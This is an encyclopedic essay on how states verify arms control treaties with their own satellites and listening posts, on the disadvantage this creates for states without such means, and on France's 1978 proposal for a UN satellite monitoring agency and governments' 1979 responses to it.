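# Unequal national monitoring capacity and proposals for a shared international monitoring agency

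## Verification by a state's own satellites and listening posts, and who is left out

National technical means of verification (NTM) are the remote monitoring systems, such as satellites, radars, seismometers and radio receivers, that a state owns and uses to check whether other states keep a treaty. The term dates from the 1972 arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government refused to allow foreign inspectors at its missile bases, so the two sides agreed to check each other from a distance and not to obstruct each other's equipment. Very few other states had such equipment. In 1978 France proposed a United Nations body, the International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA), to supply satellite observations to the states without it, but the agency was never created. Some recent drafts of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI)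 reuse the treaty clauses of the 1970s.

### Monitoring and verification

In a 1991 report on arms control in Europe, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted as national technical means (NTM) any method of collecting information without the co-operation of the state being observed. Its examples range from satellites to submarines that tap undersea cables. Most of the work consists of taking images and intercepting signals. Monitoring treaties on nuclear testing also uses seismometers, which record the shock of an underground explosion, and instruments that detect fallout.

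Hardly any of this equipment exists mainly to verify treaties. SIPRI cites an estimate that arms control used only 10 to 20 per cent of American NTM capacity at the start of the 1990s. The rest went to ordinary military intelligence, which helps to explain why the owners guard the output so closely.

Monitoring means collecting and interpreting observations of what a state does. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other information, whether that state complies with an agreement. In SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), the physicist Allan Krass illustrates where monitoring stops with an example from SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty forbade either side to modify an intercontinental missile so that its throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, rose by more than 5 per cent. A missile on a test flight radios measurements (telemetry) to its designers,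 and a foreign antenna can pick them up. Analysts use the signal to estimate the throw-weight, with a margin of error. Krass supposes that they can establish a 5 per cent change with about 50 per cent confidence. The work up to this point is monitoring. Officials then have to decide whether such uncertain evidence amounts to a violation, how much the violation would matter, and whether to raise it with the other side. Krass remarks that people agree fairly easily on what the evidence is but much less easily on what it means.

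Analysts also have to choose how sensitive to make the system. A lower detection threshold catches more real violations but produces more false alarms, and no setting avoids both missed violations and false alarms. Whoever runs the sensors chooses the threshold, and a state that receives only their conclusions relies on that choice without knowing what it was.

### How observation from orbit became acceptable

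States did not always tolerate foreign surveillance from overhead. In the 1950s President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. Moscow refused, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane flying over its missile sites. When American reconnaissance satellites followed, the Soviet government objected that they broke international law just as the U-2 flight had.

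In *Technology and politics*, a later chapter of the same SIPRI book, Krass describes the dispute as one of analogies. The American side likened space to the high seas, which are open to all, while the Soviet side at first treated it as an upward extension of national airspace. The Soviet analogy is flawed because the atmosphere rotates with the Earth and space does not, so the space above a country changes constantly. In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its objection and never explained why. Krass thinks the most likely reason is that Soviet leaders saw how useful satellites would be to them too, both against the United States and for watching everyone else. It probably helped that, from 1961 until President Carter spoke about it in 1978, US officials would not publicly admit to photographing Soviet territory from orbit.

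By 1972 both governments tolerated satellite observation, but no treaty mentioned it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of that year was the first to use the phrase "national technical means of verification", but it did not name satellites, so their acceptance stayed tacit. The treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, on the reasoning that defences on one side push the other to build more missiles. Many of its limits applied to things large enough for a satellite to find and count. Around its capital, for instance, a party could have up to 100 launchers within a radius of 150 kilometres, with radars in no more than six complexes, each at most three kilometres across. Other rules needed listening posts. The treaty also forbade testing anti-aircraft missiles against ballistic missiles, and intercepted telemetry is one of the few ways to tell what a test was for.

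### The three duties in Article XII

The opening paragraph of the short verification article, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, obliges each party to use the NTM "at its disposal" to assure itself of compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. This duty was easy to meet, since both governments intended to monitor each other anyway. The reference to international law excludes methods such as spy flights through another state's airspace. The words "at its disposal" matter more for other states, because the treaty supplies no sensors or data and each party must rely on its own.

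Paragraph 2, the non-interference clause, forbids each party to obstruct the other's national technical means (NTM) as long as they operate lawfully under paragraph 1. Blinding a satellite or jamming an antenna would violate it. Interference can also happen by accident, and under Article XIII the two governments set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could discuss such cases privately before either made an accusation.

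Paragraph 3 forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification of the treaty. A party may still camouflage anything the treaty does not regulate, and it need not change its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. For example, a shipyard that had always worked on submarines under a roof could keep it, but building a new roof to hide launchers from satellites would be a violation.

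The SALT I Interim Agreement, which the two governments signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, covered submarines and capped offensive missiles for five years. Its paragraphs on non-interference and concealment, as reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), match those of the ABM Treaty almost word for word. SALT II repeated these duties in Article XV and added an understanding that either side could encrypt its test telemetry, except where encryption impeded verification. Krass is rightly unimpressed by this understanding, because it made both interception and encryption legitimate and left only a vague line between acceptable and unacceptable encryption. In January 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of crossing that line.

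None of these agreements defines NTM, although negotiators defined many other terms. San Diego State University's *SALT II* (1979), a copy of the treaty text, defines an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary at the time, said Washington left NTM vague because it did not want to discuss its more secret systems with Moscow, and because an incomplete list would cast doubt on every system missing from it. American participants also said that the Soviet Union would not recognise US listening posts in third countries as legitimate, while the United States would accept no definition that left them out.

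### Equal rights, unequal value

Both parties to the ABM Treaty owned satellites. If a third state without satellites had joined, Article XII would have required it to verify compliance with the means at its disposal, but it would have had none. It would still have had to leave the other parties' satellites alone and not conceal its own treaty-limited weapons. The others would have owed it the same duties, but it could not have used the corresponding rights without satellites of its own.

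A state that joins a treaty without monitoring systems able to check the main parties still benefits if the satellite owners watch each other, because cheating becomes riskier and some of that deterrence protects the newcomer too. But it has to take the owners' word for what they see. Here, "smaller party" means any such state, whatever its size or wealth.

A disputed detection over the South Atlantic shows the difficulty of relying on another state's monitoring. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, had 112 parties by the end of 1984. It has no verification article, and states were expected to verify compliance by their own means. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded an ambiguous flash of light, and suspicion fell on South Africa. According to Krass, at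 least two panels of US experts concluded from the data that the satellite had probably not detected a nuclear explosion, but a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory concluded that a nuclear event had occurred. Some of those involved accused others of ignoring uncomfortable facts for political reasons.

The United States kept the data secret. Krass points out that Angola, Zimbabwe and Mozambique presumably had the most cause to worry about a South African bomb, but they could neither detect a test themselves nor examine the American record. He does not try to settle who was right about the flash, but argues that data from an internationally controlled satellite would have let any interested state run its own analysis. That seems correct, although more analyses might not have brought agreement, since American experts with the same data could not agree.

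### What the Seabed and CFE treaties offered

Governments drafting treaties with many parties knew about the problem. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of twelve miles. Article III, as reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Seabed Treaty* (1971), first gives every party the right to observe what others do on the seabed. The observer must not interfere with the activity, which reverses the duty in the ABM Treaty, where the observer is the one protected from interference. Under paragraph 5, a party may verify compliance with its own means, with full or partial assistance from another party, or through "appropriate international procedures" within the framework of the United Nations.

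This is more generous to smaller parties on paper than in practice. Krass objected in 1985 that only the two superpowers had the technology to inspect the ocean floor, which ruled out the first route for nearly every party. Krass also cites a critic who argued that under the second, a less developed state would find itself consulting one superpower in opposition to the other. The treaty mentions United Nations procedures but creates no agency to carry them out. A party with lasting doubts could refer the matter to the Security Council, where each superpower held a veto.

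Under Article III, a party whose doubts remain after the first round of consultation must notify all the others. States in the region, and any other party that asks, may then join the investigation, and whoever starts it must circulate a report. A smaller party therefore had a right to hear about a dispute and take part in it, which is more than the ABM Treaty offered any state other than the United States and the Soviet Union, but it had no way to start one using its own evidence.

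The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in 1990, capped tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals. Its Article XV protects "national or multinational technical means". The negotiators included "or multinational" to cover satellites that several states might run together, a form of pooled monitoring (in which states share sensors, data or analysts). No group of parties had such a satellite at the time. SIPRI noted in 1991 that, commercial satellites aside, only the United States and the Soviet Union could take pictures from space independently. Their best images had a ground resolution (roughly the smallest visible detail) of 10 to 15 centimetres, fine enough to identify every type of weapon under the treaty if it stood in the open. The French commercial satellite SPOT had a resolution of 10 metres, which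 shows large buildings but is far too coarse for counting tanks.

SIPRI called NTM, in a certain sense, the foundation of CFE verification, but acknowledged that most parties did not see most of the information. The smaller parties gained more from the treaty's inspection rules. In the opening phase, when inspectors checked each army's declared holdings, a state had to accept inspections of declared sites equal to 20 per cent of its "objects of verification", which were mostly military units and depots. During the reductions that followed, the figure was 10 per cent a year. No state could use more than half of another's quota in a year, so a superpower could not crowd out everyone else. A country with no space programme could send officers to count tanks in a depot, but only while the host co-operated. SIPRI noted that satellites keep working when relations turn bad.

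The CFE case also shows why an ally's satellites may be a poor substitute for one's own. Western experts at the time tended to treat cheating as militarily significant once it exceeded the limits by 20 to 30 per cent. An analyst quoted by SIPRI pointed out that cheating concentrated in one place, near Norway or Turkey for example, could threaten a single country without threatening the whole alliance. Norway might then want to be warned of violations that Washington considered too small to matter. If it relied on American images and analysts, it would also be relying on American judgement about what to report.

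### The complaint, and the reply of the two parties

Krass collected the grievances of states without NTM of their own. Discouragement and even anger were common among neutral, non-aligned and developing countries. Some of their complaints concerned the legal right to verify treaties, which is of little use to a state that cannot exercise it, but others had nothing to do with treaties. Two Egyptian authors objected that developing states had no control over military reconnaissance of their own territory, and that a satellite owner might pass strategic data about them to another state without their approval. They also thought international law was moving towards approving one-sided reconnaissance from space. In 1977 a group of equatorial countries made a related protest that the Outer Space Treaty had been drafted when developing countries lacked adequate scientific advice.

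Host countries also had a grievance, because they had no right to the data collected on their soil. Australia, Japan, China, Cuba and various members of the two European alliances let a superpower run air bases or listening posts on their territory. They might receive protection, military aid or economic concessions in return, but the owner of the equipment decided what data to share. Krass concluded that as long as a handful of states control the monitoring technology, no agreement that depends on it can be truly international, however many states sign.

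Leaving other states out can be defended on the ground that a bilateral treaty has to satisfy only its two parties. The ABM Treaty promised nothing to Sweden or Egypt, so neither had anything to verify under it. In the plainest version of Krass's definition of verification, the parties demonstrate compliance "to one another". The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper in the agency's online collection, describes the purpose of verification as "to ensure for us the benefits of SALT". Only the two parties had remedies under the treaty. If the United States found a violation, it could take it to the joint commission or, in the extreme, withdraw on six months' notice. Egypt could have done neither, even with photographs of the same violation. The talks were already slow with two delegations, and adding more could have slowed them further. Krass himself accepted that nuclear arms control could make no real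 progress until the two main nuclear powers committed themselves to it.

This reply holds up well for the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreements. It does not work for the Partial Test Ban, Seabed or CFE treaties, under which smaller parties gave up options of their own and received promises that many of them could not check. It also fails to answer the Egyptian authors' objection, since a satellite bought to watch Soviet missile fields also passes over Egypt, which had no part in the agreement that legitimized such satellites. Sweden and Japan responded to these problems by arguing for international agencies that would control their own satellites and seismic networks. By 1981 both countries had been more active than either superpower in making proposals on verification.

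### Which clauses remain in force

Most of the non-interference clauses have lapsed with the treaties that contained them. The last one covering American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was in the 2010 New START treaty.

| Treaty with a non-interference clause | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Lapsed in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended by US withdrawal in June 2002 |
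| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | In force since December 1990 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | In force since December 1990 |
| SALT II (1979) | Never entered into force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Ended in August 2019 |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Russia left in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
| START I (1991) | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Expired in February 2026 |

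The United States followed the ABM Treaty's procedure for withdrawal. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect exactly six months later, on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also protects NTM, but it has not entered into force.

Two old nuclear testing treaties between Washington and Moscow remain, and neither government is known to have withdrawn from them. Both concern underground explosions above 150 kilotons. How far they protect monitoring satellites is debatable. A satellite may photograph a test site on one pass and a missile field on the next, and an American lawyer could argue that the treaties protect the satellite whatever it is photographing. Soviet writers on space law argued in 1979 that observation beyond a treaty's own monitoring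 purpose is unlawful intelligence work, and a Russian lawyer could revive that argument today.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, still in force, gives all states free access to space, so satellites do not need these clauses for their right to fly. Krass compared an attack on another state's satellite to firing on a ship in international waters. The protection against concealment did depend on the clauses, because no general rule of international law stops a government from hiding its weapons. Since February 2026, either side may cover its missile silos without breaking a treaty. Outsiders also lose information, because a silo left uncovered for American satellites was visible to the commercial satellites whose pictures anyone can buy.

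## France's 1978 proposal for an International Satellite Monitoring Agency

On 25 May 1978, at the United Nations General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an international agency that would monitor disarmament agreements by satellite on behalf of all states, including those without satellites. *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency* (Dupuy, 1984), a legal analysis that NASA translated from the French, quotes him as saying that disarmament must proceed "under the control of all and for the benefit of all". The translation is a little misleading, because the French word *contrôle* usually means checking. Giscard wanted every state to be able to check disarmament, a more modest aim than controlling it.

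The formula comes from the French government's *Déclaration du gouvernement français sur le désarmement* (1978), a statement made four months earlier, on 25 January, in which Giscard also called for a European disarmament conference. France first proposed the satellite agency to the committee preparing the special session, in a paper of 24 February, and then described it at length in a memorandum of 30 May.

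In that memorandum, the French government (1978) justified its proposal by pointing out that two countries collected the information from observation satellites and could look at any place on Earth whenever and for as long as they chose. They already used such satellites to verify their agreements with each other. France wanted the method "placed at the service of the international community", both to monitor treaties and to establish the facts in disputes between states.

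### Two functions, and who had to agree

The International Satellite Monitoring Agency (ISMA) would have had two functions, each requiring another party's consent. It would have helped to monitor disarmament and security agreements and to investigate "a specific situation", such as a suspected violation or a threat to a state's security.

For treaties already in force, France wanted an inventory of those covering weapons or activities that a satellite could usefully observe. The agency would then offer its services to the parties, who had to accept unanimously and then decide together how its work would connect to the treaty. Either Washington or Moscow could have blocked the agency's involvement in the ABM Treaty, as could any of the Partial Test Ban Treaty's hundred or so parties in that treaty. Unanimity was therefore hardest to reach in the large treaties, which included most of the smaller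 parties.

France wanted the agency's measures to fall into "the same category" as national monitoring where a treaty already provided for it. It did not state the consequences, but the obvious one is protection from interference. Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected only the two parties' monitoring systems, so it would not have covered a United Nations satellite unless both parties agreed to treat the satellite as equivalent to their own.

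Monitoring would be easier to arrange for future treaties. The agency would draft standard clauses that negotiating states could include, and each party would then consent to monitoring when it joined, before anyone had accused it of a violation. A government that planned to cheat could still refuse the clause, but it would have to do so in front of the other delegations. France also suggested that regional security organisations might be allowed to ask for the agency's services.

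The rule for investigations was much stricter. A state could approach the agency if it had good reason to believe that another state was violating an agreement between them, or if the other state's conduct endangered its security. The agency needed the accused state's consent before investigating.

With this condition, France would have held the United Nations to a stricter rule than the superpowers followed. The United States and the Soviet Union photographed every country without asking permission, and by 1978 neither claimed that this was illegal. The memorandum contains no explanation for the condition beyond a general promise to respect the sovereign rights of states, but a dispute that Dupuy describes probably contributed to it. In the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, governments were arguing about civilian satellite data on crops, minerals and other natural resources.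 The Soviet bloc and a number of developing countries wanted to restrict who could receive data about another state's territory, while the United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands wanted to share it widely. On 19 May 1978, six days before Giscard spoke, the Soviet Union and eight other states signed a convention in Moscow that required the observed country's explicit consent before anyone passed on such data.

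Dupuy thought governments may have tolerated the superpowers' satellites partly because the superpowers kept the pictures to themselves. An agency that distributed its findings would not get the same tolerance. He expected most countries to want information about their neighbours but to object when their neighbours received information about them. A consent rule would reassure such governments enough to join, but it would also let them withhold consent when it mattered.

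France also proposed that the Security Council could call on the agency to investigate under Article 34 of the UN Charter, which lets the Council investigate any dispute or situation that might lead to international friction. The draft terms of reference at the end of the memorandum require the accused state's consent only when another state makes the request, so the Council could apparently have gone ahead without it. But the powers that sponsored the Charter had declared in 1945 that the veto covers a decision to investigate, so any of the five permanent members, including France, could have blocked a request. The Charter requires a member to abstain from such a vote when it is a party to the dispute, but a permanent member could still use its veto to protect an ally.

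### From a processing centre to satellites of its own

France accepted that the agency could not begin with satellites, because they cost too much. It proposed three stages and left their timing to the agency's statute.

In stage 1 the agency would run a centre for interpreting satellite images and would not need satellites of its own. States with satellites would supply the images under individually negotiated arrangements. France insisted that the centre employ its own analysts so that the agency would have some independence from the start. This would have met part of the smaller parties' complaint, because they would no longer have had to accept an American or Soviet analyst's interpretation, but they would still have depended on the satellite owners for images. When a Vela satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979, for example, a UN centre could have examined the data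 only if Washington had released them.

In stage 2 the agency would build ground stations to receive data directly from other states' satellites. Dupuy describes the options in a paper that the French expert gave to a UN study group in June 1979. The agency might build a network able to receive from many kinds of satellite, or use existing national stations built for Landsat, the American civilian satellite that surveyed natural resources. Either way, it would receive data only at the quality the owners had agreed to provide. A direct link would make it harder for an owner to hold back an awkward picture after the satellite had taken it. But the owner would still decide where to point the camera, and could encrypt the signal if it no longer wanted to share.

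The agency would acquire its own satellites only in stage 3. It could then choose its own targets and would no longer have to worry that someone had tampered with the data.

The proposal's weak point is getting to stage 1. The French expert tried to make this easier by promising that owners would not have to reveal their satellites' full performance or sensitive technical information. Dupuy was unconvinced, because the two space powers already had all the information they wanted and no duty to share it. He could see no argument that would persuade them to give away an advantage, except perhaps when they wanted to sound out allies on a matter that concerned them.

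Later supporters of the idea tried to bypass the superpowers by starting with civilian images. Hubert Curien, the head of the French space agency CNES, suggested this at a colloquium in 1981, according to a press report that appears online as the Scoville Fellowship's *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head*. Speaking for himself and not for his government, he proposed that analysts train on pictures from existing civilian satellites. They could also set up test zones where observers on the ground would check the images against what they saw. In a second phase, the agency might have its own data channel on other states' satellites and some limited control over them. In a third, it would have its own spacecraft. He did not think that such a system would be "of earthshaking significance". Dorn (1986), in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*, also wanted to begin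 with a centre that interpreted commercially available images.

This would have allowed the centre to open without superpower help. But the French SPOT satellite had a resolution of only 10 metres, whereas Dorn considers 2 metres good enough to tell a tank from a jeep. A centre that relied on SPOT images could have watched the construction of airfields and large bases, but not much more.

### Members, money and secrecy

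France wanted ISMA to be a specialised agency of the United Nations. Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, are separate organisations with their own founding treaties, members and budgets. Any member of the UN or of another specialised agency could join ISMA. Dupuy lists some alternatives, such as a technical office under the General Assembly or the Security Council, but prefers France's choice because it guaranteed the agency's autonomy. Because the agency would be autonomous, no state would have to join, and a state that stayed out would not owe it money or data.

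Two bodies would govern the agency: a plenary of all members and a smaller organ with balanced representation of the world's regions. By 1979, according to Dupuy's summary, the French plan also gave the space powers places on the smaller organ. In 1978 France left the decision-making rules to a committee of experts. It did not say how either body would vote, or which would decide whether a complaint had enough merit to pursue.

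Members would fund the agency through compulsory contributions, under rules like those of the UN budget, and could also make voluntary payments. A state that lent the agency satellites or other equipment might have their value counted as part of its payment. The agency could also charge for its services, especially to states that used it to monitor a treaty between them.

That arrangement depends heavily on who joins. Dupuy pointed out that without the space powers, the poorer countries would have to contribute very large sums, and the cost estimates were already in dispute by September 1979. He also thought the agency would have to consider weighting votes by financial contribution, because otherwise members who paid little could make decisions that nobody would fund. Weighted votes would have brought back some of the inequality the agency was meant to correct, since smaller parties could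 have had access to the images but little say over which areas the satellites observed.

France proposed a single rule on secrecy, which was that the agency could use the information it collected or received only to perform its own tasks. A member could therefore not ask it to locate a neighbour's mineral deposits or targets to bomb. The rule would also have excluded one of the attractions Curien mentioned in 1981, that the same satellites could do non-military Earth observation at no extra cost. It is unclear how the rule would bind a government that had already received a report.

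An arbitration committee would hear disputes between states, or between a state and the agency, if other peaceful means failed. France promised to provide a draft clause later. As outlined, arbitration might have settled whether the agency had misused an image or overcharged for its work. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that arbitrators could order an investigation that the accused state had refused.

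### A complaint about a border zone

An invented case shows how the parts of the proposal would work together. Two neighbours, Tavia and Ordan, have a treaty that bans tanks from a strip of land on each side of their border. Neither owns a satellite, and Ordan is allied to a superpower. Tavian border guards have heard engines at night and found fresh tracks, but a ridge hides most of the Ordanian side.

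At stage 1, Tavia takes its evidence to the agency. If the agency accepts that Tavia has good reason for suspicion, it asks Ordan for permission to investigate. Ordan can refuse, which ends the complaint. It can also take two weeks to reply, move its tanks behind the ridge in the meantime, and then agree. Asking for consent warns Ordan, which is a serious defect when the evidence can be moved.

Tavia could turn to the Security Council, but Ordan's ally can veto the request. Tavia might have done better to ask the agency to monitor the treaty permanently, but if the treaty is older than the agency, that also requires Ordan's consent. Tavia could avoid needing that consent only if the two countries had included the agency's standard clause in the treaty when they signed it.

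If Ordan agrees promptly, perhaps because it thinks its tanks are well hidden, the agency must ask the satellite owners for images. Ordan's ally may reply that clouds covered the area or that it had no satellite overhead, and the agency cannot check. The rival superpower might gladly send pictures that embarrass its opponent's ally. At stage 1, Tavia's chances therefore depend less on the strength of its case than on whether one of the superpowers finds the case useful. A complaint against a country that both superpowers wished to protect would get no pictures.

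If the images arrive, the agency's analysts look for vehicles and write a report. Under the French plan of 1979, as Dupuy describes it, members would get a factual account in plain language instead of the raw images, which most of them could not interpret. The account would cover matters such as the size of a troop movement or whether a demilitarised zone was still empty of forces. The agency would do the monitoring but leave verification, in this case deciding whether Ordan had broken the treaty, to the states concerned and to political bodies such as the Security Council. Dupuy left open whether only the two countries and the Council should see the report or every member of the agency.

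Tavia might then read that analysts had counted thirty tank-sized objects in the forbidden strip. Ordan could answer that they were dummies or tractors. The French expert warned that satellites often provide grounds for a fuller inquiry rather than proof, and Dupuy adds that technicians can interpret the same data differently. Settling the matter would require an on-site inspection, which normally needs Ordan's permission again.

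At stage 3 the agency has its own satellites, so Ordan's ally can no longer withhold pictures and Tavia no longer needs a superpower to take an interest. But Ordan's right to refuse is as strong as it was at stage 1, because France did not tie the consent rule to the agency's equipment. The ally also keeps its veto in the Council. The agency's staff might therefore have to wait for permission to investigate even while one of its satellites passed over the strip several times a week.

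The French expert's plan of 1979 offered a partial remedy. The agency would build a bank of images of every member's territory, and each state would consent to this observation when it joined. If Tavia complained, analysts could compare new pictures of the border with old ones. Dupuy adds that the bank would hold only data whose use did not affect a member's vital interests, and a government could easily claim that images of its tank deployments affected them. Ordan could also decline to join. Still, getting a state's consent when it joins is clearly better than seeking it after an accusation, and it is hard to see why France did not propose this from the start.

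### What France stood to gain

France was an unusual advocate for states without satellites, since it had nuclear weapons and a space programme and would soon have observation satellites. The government also had critics at home, and it could offer a satellite agency as a contribution to disarmament without giving up any warheads. The Christian Science Monitor's *The French touch on disarmament*, a January 1980 article written in the voice of the French government, opens with the observation that the French people accepted the need for their own security capabilities but wondered whether their country was doing enough for disarmament.

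France may also have had a commercial and diplomatic interest in the agency. Dupuy names the future French satellite SPOT as a system that could supply images to the agency's ground stations in stage 2. France had proposed that equipment lent to the agency could count towards a member's payments, so it might have paid part of its share in images. It might also have sat on the smaller governing organ as a space power. However, the memorandum does not mention SPOT, and these possible benefits are weak evidence of why France made the proposal.

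Dorn reverses the connection between the two projects. He wrote in 1986 that France went ahead with SPOT, together with Sweden and Belgium, because international support for the agency was so slow to come. This is doubtful, because French plans for the agency already treated SPOT as a future source of data in 1979. SPOT's coarse images also made it a poor replacement for the agency. Curien's remark in 1981 that a military counterpart would follow SPOT indicates that France by then intended to acquire its own reconnaissance satellites, whatever happened at the United Nations.

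The special session only took note of the French proposal, in paragraph 125(d) of its final document, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983). France had asked for a small committee of experts, chosen with regard to geography, to work out the details. In December 1978 the General Assembly approved a study by 121 votes to none, with 18 abstentions, including both superpowers. The text of the resolution gave governments until 31 March 1979 to submit their views, and the experts were to start work on 1 May.

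## How governments answered the proposal in 1979

On 14 December 1978 the General Assembly voted to study the French proposal, with 121 votes in favour, none against and 18 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *84th Plenary Meeting*, 1978). The United States was the only Western country to abstain. The Soviet Union also abstained, along with Cuba, Mongolia and all its Warsaw Pact allies except Romania. Romania and China voted in favour. Most of the other abstainers, including Angola and Mozambique, were close to Moscow at the time.

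The vote is weak evidence of support for the agency because the resolution, which France and 26 other states had sponsored, asked only for governments' views and an expert study. The written replies are better evidence, since governments had to give some account of what they liked or feared. The Secretary-General published 38 replies in the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979), including one from France but none from the Soviet Union. Only 36 of the 121 governments that had voted yes replied, and some said little. Kenya and Mauritius sent a sentence each, and Venezuela reported that a group of experts had started work but gave no opinion.

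In *Peacekeeping Satellites*, Dorn (1987) counts 21 of the replies as short statements of support without reservations. That overstates their support, since Greece endorsed only the group of experts, Kuwait reserved its final view until it had read the study, and New Zealand wanted to compare all the pending proposals for verification bodies before anyone acted on one. Only India said plainly that it would be willing to join, and no government offered money or satellite images.

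### What the supporters argued

Austria gave the fullest account of why states without satellites should object to being unable to monitor weapons themselves. It complained of the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing the long-range nuclear weapons that endangered every country. Only the powers that owned these weapons could check each other's, and Austria considered this one of the main reasons other states distrusted them. It concluded that an agency would benefit the superpowers too, by reducing that distrust. This argument seems unlikely to have persuaded Washington or Moscow, since Austrian distrust did them very little harm.

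Dorn quotes these passages at length but attributes them to Australia, which did not reply. The error matters because Australia hosted American listening posts, so the same complaint would have been much more surprising from Australia than from neutral Austria.

Austria also argued that an agency could reduce the risk of nuclear war by mistake. In a crisis, each power's analysts study their own data while expecting the worst of the other side, and may take a harmless movement for preparations to attack. Analysts at an independent body would have less reason to expect the worst, and their reading of events might calm both governments. The argument has some force for a crisis that builds over days or weeks, with troops gathering near a border, but very little for a suspected missile launch, when a government would have perhaps half an hour to decide. A power would also have to believe the agency's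 analysts over its own, and in the first two stages of the French plan those analysts would be using data from the powers' satellites.

The Netherlands made a narrower and therefore stronger case. It wrote that where the verification of a treaty depended vitally on satellites, the agency "could obviously fill a need" of the parties that could not launch their own. Because this argument concerns only states that have signed the treaty, it avoids the objection that the parties to a bilateral treaty owe nothing to outsiders, which is a fair objection to Austria's complaint about American and Soviet missiles. The Netherlands also found the idea interesting for the peaceful settlement of disputes, but it declined to comment in detail on the technical, financial, legal and political problems.

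Supporters disagreed about who should see the results. Romania wanted every state involved in a disarmament measure to have equal access to the data. It also wanted the agency to send its findings to all governments and the public, and the findings to count as proof before any bodies responsible for compliance. Spain, by contrast, asked for safeguards to stop any member from using the data against another country's security. Portugal asked the experts to respect both every party's right to hear about violations and the principle of non-interference in internal affairs. Yugoslavia called for both equal access to all information and activities acceptable to the countries under observation. These two conditions are in tension because a country is least likely to accept observation when its neighbours will see everything.

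Romania also proposed that the most heavily armed countries should at first lend the agency a system of satellites free of charge, and that funds released by disarmament could later support it. The second idea is circular, because the agency was meant to help bring about disarmament and would have needed a budget before it succeeded.

Spain sent the most technical reply. It thought an agency that borrowed other states' images would be "far from perfect", and that only the third stage of the French plan, with satellites of its own, would make the agency fully effective. Even that stage was incomplete in Spain's view, because France had not mentioned launching bases. Spain listed four things the agency must be able to do without help:

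- launch satellites
- receive their data
- process the data
- interpret the results

Spain included launches because the agency's two functions need different kinds. Monitoring a treaty requires continuous observation, so the agency can schedule launches years ahead and keep some spares. In a conflict, it needs an emergency launch before fighting breaks out, and a state that rents out its rockets can delay that launch as easily as it can withhold a picture. Besides radio transmission, Spain wanted the agency to use film capsules, which a satellite ejects and an aircraft catches in the air, because film gave sharper images.

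Spain was right about where dependence would arise, but the launch vehicles it listed show how difficult full autonomy would be. It named Soviet rockets, the American space shuttle and the European Ariane, which had not yet flown.

### Doubts among governments that had voted yes

Canada and the United Kingdom both voted for the study, but their replies largely raised problems. Canada wanted the experts to establish what the agency would do before anyone built it, beginning with which existing treaties satellites could usefully monitor. It noted that satellites collect far more than the verification of any one treaty requires, so somebody would have to limit what the agency gathered. Only Canada pointed out that an analyst can learn rather little from a single picture of a military base, since much of a picture's value comes from comparison with older ones of the same place. The agency would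 therefore need a library of pictures, and staff to keep processing them for as long as it existed. Canada expected these continuing costs to matter at least as much as the price of satellites and launches.

The British government asked who would build, operate and pay for the satellites, who would choose the areas to observe, and how members would avoid quarrels over interpretation and access. It also warned against any move that might prejudice the verification of existing agreements. It did not explain the warning, but it may have feared that a long debate about a UN satellite would reopen the question of whether states were allowed to photograph each other from orbit, which the superpowers had settled without much public discussion.

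Several governments considered whether the agency would need the support of states able to launch satellites. Japan thought it essential to obtain those states' agreement, and asked the experts to take full account of American and Soviet views. Finland wrote that states with the relevant technology would be in a "crucial position" in determining whether the proposal was practicable. Belgium suggested starting with an inquiry among them. Spain did not think their help was indispensable, but expected the agency to need considerable time without it. One of the two states with the most to contribute had already refused when the Secretary-General published these replies in August 1979.

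### The American reply

The United States had made its opposition clear before the vote. According to Dorn, its ambassador described the proposal in the autumn of 1978 as premature, costly, ill-suited and controversial. Its written reply of 12 April 1979, in the United Nations collection, is much more careful. It concludes that an agency would be "neither feasible nor desirable in the foreseeable future", and it is the only one of the 38 replies to argue at length that an agency would fail. Governments wrote separately, and the supporters' replies do not refer to the American one, but they bear on most of its objections, some much more effectively than others.

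The United States' first concern was how the agency would decide where to point the satellites, which data to analyse, what the findings were and who would receive them. It doubted that governments would leave such choices to a director and staff, and expected them to reserve the important ones for a plenary or an executive organ. Requiring consensus there would let any member block a decision, and the agency would soon be paralysed. If the body voted instead, a state could lose on a matter close to its vital security, which many states, large and small, would probably not accept even if votes were weighted.

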